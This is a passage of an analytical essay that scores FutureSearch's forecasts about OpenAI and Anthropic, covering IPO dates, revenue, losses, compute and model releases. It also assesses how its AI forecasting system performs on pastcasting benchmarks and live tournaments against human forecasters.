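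OpenAI hasn't listed yet. In March, FutureSearch's median forecast for its first trading day was May 2027. In June the median moved to March 2027, over the summer to July 2027, in October to March 2028, and on November 14 to October 2027. The median is now November 16, 2027. It is odd that the median moved five months earlier within four weeks, because the only news FutureSearch gives for the November update is that OpenAI had raised private money at about $1.25 trillion, and in October FutureSearch had argued that raising such money would reduce the pressure to list. Its median for OpenAI's first-day value is $1.55 trillion, with an interval from $670 billion to $4.25 trillion.

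### Model releases and benchmark scores

In August, FutureSearch gave a 75% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6 in the second half of 2026 and that it wouldn't be a step-change model, meaning one that leads most major AI benchmarks for four consecutive weeks after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group on September 3. FutureSearch resolved the forecast as yes because Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on two prominent measures at launch, and Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on one of them 19 days later. The forecast's Brier score was 0.06.

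The grade looks right, although two measures don't establish a majority and FutureSearch doesn't list the benchmarks that count. By its own reckoning, no model has met the standard since GPT-4 in early 2023. It was harder to forecast whether GPT-6 would come out in time, because OpenAI had halted Astra's development on August 7 over its hacking abilities.

FutureSearch also forecast the return of two suspended Anthropic models. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful, restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that a model of this class would be generally available again by the end of the year. Fable returned on July 1, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.04.

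FutureSearch did less well on the details. *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) considers four possible motives for the order: political leverage (52%), a real worry about foreign access (30%), an honest mistake (10%) and a dangerous capability (8%). FutureSearch forecast what would happen under each motive and weighted the results, reaching a median of July 9 for Fable's return to American users, which was eight days off. When FutureSearch (2026) asked for the date directly, without the scenarios, it got July 2, which was one day off.

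FutureSearch was also proud of having been less optimistic than the markets about Fable's return. The market odds of a return by July 1 fell from almost 60% in mid-June to about 30% by June 25, close to FutureSearch's 29%. FutureSearch described this as the market coming back to its number. Fable returned on July 1, so the markets' mid-June odds were more accurate.

FutureSearch's worst miss was giving customers outside the United States a 5% chance of regaining access by July 1. It thought they might well have to wait until 2027. They regained access the same day as Americans, which makes the Brier score 0.90. FutureSearch had listed the order in which groups would return among its most confident conclusions, because the order was the same in all four of its scenarios. But the same forecaster had produced all four, assuming each time that the government would find it much harder to readmit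 foreigners, so the four results weren't independent evidence.

FutureSearch says it did well on three of its four main forecasts and clearly missed the fourth. One of the three favorable grades is generous, because FutureSearch had predicted a compromise in which Americans regained access under a verification system while foreign access stayed limited. The actual settlement restored access worldwide with a new safety filter.

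FutureSearch now gives a 92% chance that a model of this class will be available to commercial customers on May 21, 2027. It notes that the June suspension lasted 18 days, so another of similar length would affect the outcome only if it covered that date.

FutureSearch was too cautious about Anthropic's progress on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On August 6, after Anthropic released a model that scored slightly below its flagship's 80.3%, FutureSearch lowered its median forecast for Anthropic's best score in May 2027 to 84.3%. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 89.9%, more than nine points above the earlier flagship. The forecast had allowed for a gain of four points by May 2027. FutureSearch has since raised its median to 95.6%.

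### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's S-1 gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second, when the company made its first quarterly operating profit. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to company statements collected by Willison (2026). FutureSearch (2026) puts the run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October.

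FutureSearch's median for the end of May 2027 is now $128 billion, with an interval from $92 billion to $188 billion. Unlike its forecasts for OpenAI, which only rose, this one has both risen and fallen, from $93 billion in June to $140 billion on August 20, $112 billion on October 16 and $128 billion on November 14.

The October cut looks like an overreaction. FutureSearch lowered its forecast by a fifth just after Anthropic reported that quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to about 45%, but the run rate then grew by 14% in October. Reaching the current median forecast of $128 billion requires growth of a little under 7% a month from there, compared with an average of about 7.5% since July. The median is therefore a fairly simple extrapolation that allows for some slowing, and nothing so far contradicts it.

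### OpenAI's losses

FutureSearch expects OpenAI to report a loss of about $64 billion for 2026 under US accounting rules (GAAP), with an interval from $52 billion to $89.5 billion. FutureSearch's IPO forecast gives $65 billion. The figure most people quote, $14 billion, comes from internal OpenAI projections described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

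FutureSearch mostly attributes the gap to accounting, since the $14 billion leaves out stock pay and non-cash changes in value. But the quarterly numbers that FutureSearch (2026) used point to a different explanation. This table groups them by type of cost, assuming stock pay was about $2.5 billion in the quarters for which FutureSearch gives no figure.

| Part of the forecast loss for 2026 | Amount |
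|---|---|
| Operating loss before stock pay | about $40 billion |
| Stock pay | about $10 billion |
| First-quarter change in the value of investors' rights | $12.4 billion |
| Further changes of this kind | $3 to $4 billion |
| Interest income | minus $2 to $3 billion |

If the $14 billion projection was for the first row, OpenAI is on course to lose nearly three times as much as it expected, so about half of the $50 billion gap comes from a real deterioration in the business.

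The forecast looks fairly likely to be right. OpenAI lost $21.3 billion in the first quarter and $12.3 billion, before interest and other items, in the second. FutureSearch estimates a loss of $13.5 billion for the third on the same basis, which would bring the total to around $47 billion.

The main risk is that FutureSearch asks only for the "cumulative net loss", which could refer to more than one figure. In 2025, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss attributable to the company of $38.5 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its total net loss, including minority owners' share, was $60.4 billion. If there is a similar split in 2026, the choice of figure could decide whether the outcome falls inside the interval.

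### Computing capacity

FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI's data center capacity at the end of 2027 is 8.2 gigawatts (GW), up from about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To reach that, capacity would have to slightly more than double each year.

A copy of the forecast from the summer has a median of 2.2 GW. In that version, FutureSearch (2026) mostly added up sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with Oracle and SoftBank, and wasn't sure whether to count capacity rented from Microsoft and others. The new forecast counts all providers. OpenAI already had 1.9 GW by that measure, so 2.2 GW would have meant little growth in two years. Much of the increase in the forecast therefore probably comes from the change in what FutureSearch was counting.

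There is little evidence yet on the 8.2 GW forecast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, was running at 0.6 GW in April, and projected more than 9 GW across the project's US sites by 2029. FutureSearch notes that about 40% of US data centers planned for 2026 are late and that OpenAI has dropped plans to expand Abilene beyond about 1.2 GW. Reaching 8.2 GW a year from now would take a lot of capacity from other providers.

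FutureSearch wrote on its May 2025 page that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips and seemed on track for a million by early 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* expected xAI's Colossus 2 data center to reach the computing power of 1.4 million H100s during 2026. That broadly supports FutureSearch on xAI's scale, but newer chips each have the computing power of several H100s, so xAI could reach that total with far fewer than a million chips.

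FutureSearch repeated a plan for Stargate to have 64,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips by the end of 2026. Those chips would need about 0.3 GW, assuming roughly 4 to 5 kilowatts each, including cooling. Stargate's Abilene site had twice that much power by April, so Stargate seems to have grown faster than FutureSearch expected.

### Why these forecasts are hard to score

FutureSearch rewrites its main forecast pages in place and lists the changes at the bottom. Most of the comparisons above depend on these lists, which usually record only medians. For example, the June forecast of Anthropic's value was $1.10 trillion, but we can't tell whether its interval included $1.28 trillion. The 2.2 GW capacity forecast isn't listed.

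FutureSearch gives each published forecast its own page at what *Published forecasts* calls a "permanent public URL", though the page's content can change. FutureSearch says that until October 16, the pages for OpenAI's listing date and data center capacity still showed forecasts from June 10, although it had replaced both in July.

On August 29, FutureSearch's system produced new forecasts of Anthropic's IPO date and first-day value, but the author decided not to use them. FutureSearch didn't publish the rejected numbers, so readers can't check whether the author or the system was closer.

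Some of FutureSearch's forecasts may be hard to score. It puts the chance that OpenAI releases a step-change model before its IPO at 28%, 36% or 38%, depending on the method. It uses 38% to value the company, but a future grader could pick any of the three. Other forecasts may never have a reported figure to be scored against. FutureSearch expects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, to reach a run rate of $26.5 billion by May 2027, but the S-1 doesn't give a figure for Claude Code.

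FutureSearch has also left old text next to new numbers. It still describes its forecast for a weekly usage limit on one of Anthropic's subscription plans, though it dropped that forecast on November 14 after Anthropic renamed the plan. It also predicts that Anthropic's best model will keep its price of $50 per million output tokens (the units of text a model produces), but gives this a 10% chance.

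FutureSearch's wording conflicts most clearly with its probabilities in a list of six predictions about OpenAI. It says it would "take the over on" all six, which readers will take to mean that it thinks each is more likely than not, but it gives three of them probabilities of 41%, 14% and 9%. The 9% prediction was about advertising revenue, which has reportedly reached the predicted level. The wording was therefore about right and the probability was badly wrong, so FutureSearch could count the same forecast as a success or a failure.

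## How well does its forecasting system do in benchmarks and tournaments?

FutureSearch has made few forecasts about AI companies, and many of them depend on the same events, so they show little about its system's general accuracy. But the system has answered thousands of questions on other subjects, in a benchmark that FutureSearch built and in competitions that other organizations run. It is one of the best AI forecasters on short-term questions. FutureSearch sells access to the agent it tested on the benchmark.

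### How pastcasting works

Pastcasting tests a forecaster on questions that have already resolved, which avoids the usual wait of months for events to happen. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) gives the example of whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. The AI agent starts at a simulated date in October, researches the question in a frozen collection of web pages, and gives a probability, which is scored immediately.

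No such strike took place. Claude Opus 4.6 had given a 72% chance, largely because the union's president had threatened one. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, and its rationale was that negotiations were making progress and the union usually allowed the government some time. Claude's Brier score was 0.52 and FutureSearch's was 0.09 (lower is better).

The agent finds pages through RetroSearch, FutureSearch's imitation of Google. According to FutureSearch, RetroSearch runs the query on the live web, drops every page that isn't in the frozen collection, uses a small language model to write new snippets for the rest, and returns them in Google's format. It also blocks documents from after the simulated date. But because the results come from a live search, later events may have pushed some pages up the rankings. This could make every agent do slightly better than it would on live questions.

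### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch's pastcasting benchmark is called Bench to the Future (BTF). *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition and found its results comparable to those of live forecasting. That edition had only 299 questions, and an earlier version of *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* called them easy and correlated. The second and third editions are much larger.

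| Edition | Questions | FutureSearch | Best single model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2, April 2026 | 1,417 | 0.119 | 0.130 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| BTF-3, earlier version | 1,907 | 0.122 | about 0.132 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| BTF-3, latest version | 2,386 | 0.116 | 0.120 (Claude Opus 5) |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the questions differ. BTF-3 also includes questions with numerical answers, which count three times as much as yes-or-no questions. The two BTF-2 scores cover 1,367 of the questions, because technical problems affected the other 50.

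Even gaps this small matter. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier penalty for the mistake is (*p* − *q*)². A forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question would therefore score 0.01 worse, on average, than one who always gives the true probability. Being about seven points off would make the score 0.005 worse.

Such gaps are also hard to detect. FutureSearch's latest score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.109 to 0.123, and Opus 5's is 0.113 to 0.128. Most of this uncertainty comes from how surprising the outcomes were, which affects both systems. FutureSearch therefore compares them question by question and averages the differences, which cancels much of the shared uncertainty. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026) uses this method to measure a gap to within about 0.003 with 1,810 questions.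 The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 100 questions it would be about 0.013, too large to detect a gap of 0.01.

By this method, FutureSearch's lead over Opus 5 is 0.005 and very unlikely to be luck. But FutureSearch's system combines several runs, and Opus 5 is one of the models it uses. The lead shows that FutureSearch can improve on Opus 5 by adding to it, which is less impressive than beating it independently. Epoch AI leaves FutureSearch out of its chart of the results because the system combines runs.

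Some of the improvement is also easy to get. On BTF-2, a plain average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, almost halfway from Opus 4.6's 0.130 to FutureSearch's 0.119. FutureSearch got the rest from methods such as giving agents its forecasts on related questions, correcting for past over- or underconfidence, and looking for biases in the agents' reasoning.

The BTF-3 leaderboard results also depend on how FutureSearch ran the other models. It ran the Claude models at very high reasoning effort, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. It also found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.009 better in OpenAI's own agent software than in FutureSearch's, at about four times the cost. That gain is nearly twice FutureSearch's lead over Opus 5, so a single model might be able to match its system.

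The biggest reason for caution is that FutureSearch develops its system on this benchmark. It can test a change on the whole question set within hours, for around $2,000, and keep whatever improves the score. Some of those changes will improve results on these particular questions without making the system better at forecasting. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and treats live tournaments as the real test.

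### Did the models already know the answers?

A language model can't really forecast a past event that was in its training data. On BTF-2, for example, Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to be using knowledge from after the questions' simulated date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak into tests on past events in many ways.

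The risk that a model learned the answers in training is most obvious for Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026, while BTF-3's questions start in late April or May. FutureSearch asked it about five prominent events from May, including the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. Its advantage over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most models. In its biggest wins, the important sources all came from before the simulated date.

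Five questions is a small test, but together the checks make it unlikely that Opus 5 was recalling many of the outcomes from its training data. They can't rule out that training on news from spring 2026 helped it choose what to search for, even if that training didn't include the outcomes. FutureSearch's system would have the same advantage, because it uses Opus 5.

### Live tournaments

Live tournaments avoid the leakage problem, because nobody knows the answers yet. They also stop FutureSearch from choosing the questions or grading itself. FutureSearch reports these standings:

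| Competition | FutureSearch | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament, summer 2026 | 2nd of 284 (5,783.66 points) | laertes, a bot (5,803.42) |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | above the third-placed human (1,021.50) | laertes (1,098.53) |
| Market Pulse Challenge, third quarter of 2026 | above the second-placed human (1,363.41) | MarcosO, a human (1,457.09) |
| ForecastBench | 19th of 506 (67.6) | model-4 (69.5) |

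Metaculus' peer scores measure how a forecaster did against everyone else on the same questions. The summer bot tournament was to have 300 to 500 questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* page, so the gap between first and second place was less than a tenth of a point per question, which is effectively a tie. FutureSearch had reported being first of 163 partway through, but its drop to second is almost no evidence about its skill.

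The standings may not be final. FutureSearch collected them before a tournament that started on November 2 had been scored. Metaculus published its analysis of the summer season on December 1, counting 274 bots instead of 284. ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, so ranks there can change.

FutureSearch has placed between first and 17th in the 11 scored rounds of MiniBench, a two-week Metaculus tournament, since June, and has won three of them. It placed 17th in the most recent round, when 407 bots took part, compared with 111 in the first. It finished in the top 6% every time, which would be very hard to do by luck, so this record is better evidence than any single rank.

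Its earlier record is limited. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the account "futuresearch" came 41st and answered only 51 of 297 questions. Metaculus notes that the bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but that a bot with so few answers may have been lucky. In the second quarter of 2025, none of the ten bots that Metaculus picked to face professional forecasters was entered under FutureSearch's name, though companies can enter under other names. FutureSearch says that professionals beat its bot in earlier seasons.

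### Has AI passed the best human forecasters?

In September 2024, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticized four papers that claimed AI could forecast as well as people or better. It proposed that a superhuman forecaster should consistently beat the crowd's forecast on many randomly chosen questions from a good forecasting site. FutureSearch judged that no AI was likely to be close to this standard, although some could already beat experienced individuals. The company declared a conflict of interest because simple AI forecasters that worked well would have made much of its own work obsolete.

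FutureSearch's criticisms were sound. One paper used only 31 questions and defined "equally good" so loosely that someone who always answered 50% would have counted as matching the human crowd. In another, the AI beat the crowd only after an adjustment to its forecasts that was not applied to the human ones. FutureSearch also warned that it is extremely hard to keep information about the answers from leaking to the AI when the questions have already resolved.

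By mid-2026, Schwarz himself had said in an interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that FutureSearch now claims the superhuman level has arrived. He was much more careful later in the interview, when he pointed to ForecastBench, Metaculus and profits on prediction markets but said that none of the three was very credible on its own. In its post on pastcasting, FutureSearch calls it an open question whether the best humans are still ahead. The company sells AI forecasts, so it now has a commercial interest in saying that AI is ahead.

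Metaculus runs the most direct comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, a team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the other team gave it. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points per question, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%. In spring 2026 they led by only 1.25 points, equivalent to 50.6% against 50%.

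The professionals' spring lead over the bots could easily have been luck (p = 0.247). But Metaculus warns against calling the result a tie, because 99 questions are too few to show that the two teams are equally good. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly caught up because many of their wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

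The gap has since narrowed further. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Since FutureSearch was near the top of that season's bot tournament, this is good evidence that its system is close to the best humans, but not that it has passed them.

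ForecastBench gives a more favorable picture, but its comparison with human forecasters is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in July that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, doesn't name FutureSearch among them, though FutureSearch says its bot is also ahead of the median superforecaster. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on today's questions.

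Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* and calls for a proper competition. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current market price, and none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is a serious gap in the evidence because FutureSearch's standard in 2024 was to beat the crowd.

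### Does this skill carry over to financial forecasts?

Tournament questions usually resolve within weeks or months, but in May 2025 FutureSearch forecast OpenAI's revenue for mid-2027, about two years ahead. The longest test it describes in detail used forecasts made 60 days ahead. When it ran Claude Opus 4.8 in its own agent software, accuracy on yes-or-no questions hardly changed between 30 and 60 days. That is encouraging, but 60 days is less than a tenth of the time covered by the revenue forecast.

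The subjects also differ. Most BTF-2 questions were about politics, regulation, courts and international conflict, and only about 12% concerned the economy and markets. The Market Pulse Challenge is entirely about finance, so it is closer to FutureSearch's financial work, and FutureSearch beat all but one human there. That result is a reason to take its short-term financial forecasts seriously, but the prediction market did clearly better than its late-October forecast of when Anthropic would list, which was also short-term.

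Long-term forecasts about AI companies depend more on whether something unprecedented happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that we still need to learn how quickly its performance drops on other kinds. Schwarz says one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to FutureSearch's system on ordinary near-term questions but to beat it easily in a world that AI has transformed. Schwarz disagrees but admits that this is hard to test.

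FutureSearch reports that expert forecasters who reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts found serious reasoning errors in 24. A common error was relying on how often something had happened in the past, even after circumstances had changed. FutureSearch made a similar mistake in its 2025 revenue forecast when it expected OpenAI's growth to slow, just before coding agents took off. That forecast didn't come from FutureSearch's tournament system, which might have avoided the mistake.

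Schwarz says that people made FutureSearch's first forecasts about AI, followed by teams of people and AI, and that AI now does much more of the work. The May 2025 revenue forecast comes from the middle period, so a good tournament result in 2026 is only weak evidence about it. The forecast resolves in mid-2027, when its method will be two years old, so its result will also be weak evidence about the system FutureSearch uses by then. Schwarz made a similar point about a portfolio of stocks that FutureSearch had picked ten months earlier, saying its success mainly showed that the method had been good when the stocks were picked.

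Estimating undisclosed facts, as FutureSearch did in its 2024 breakdown of OpenAI's revenue, is a different skill. The closest test of it is Deep Research Bench, a set of 169 web research tasks that FutureSearch built with saved copies of web pages and carefully checked answers. The best model on its June 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.553 out of 1. The leaderboard covers only individual models, so it doesn't show how well FutureSearch's full system or its staff would do.
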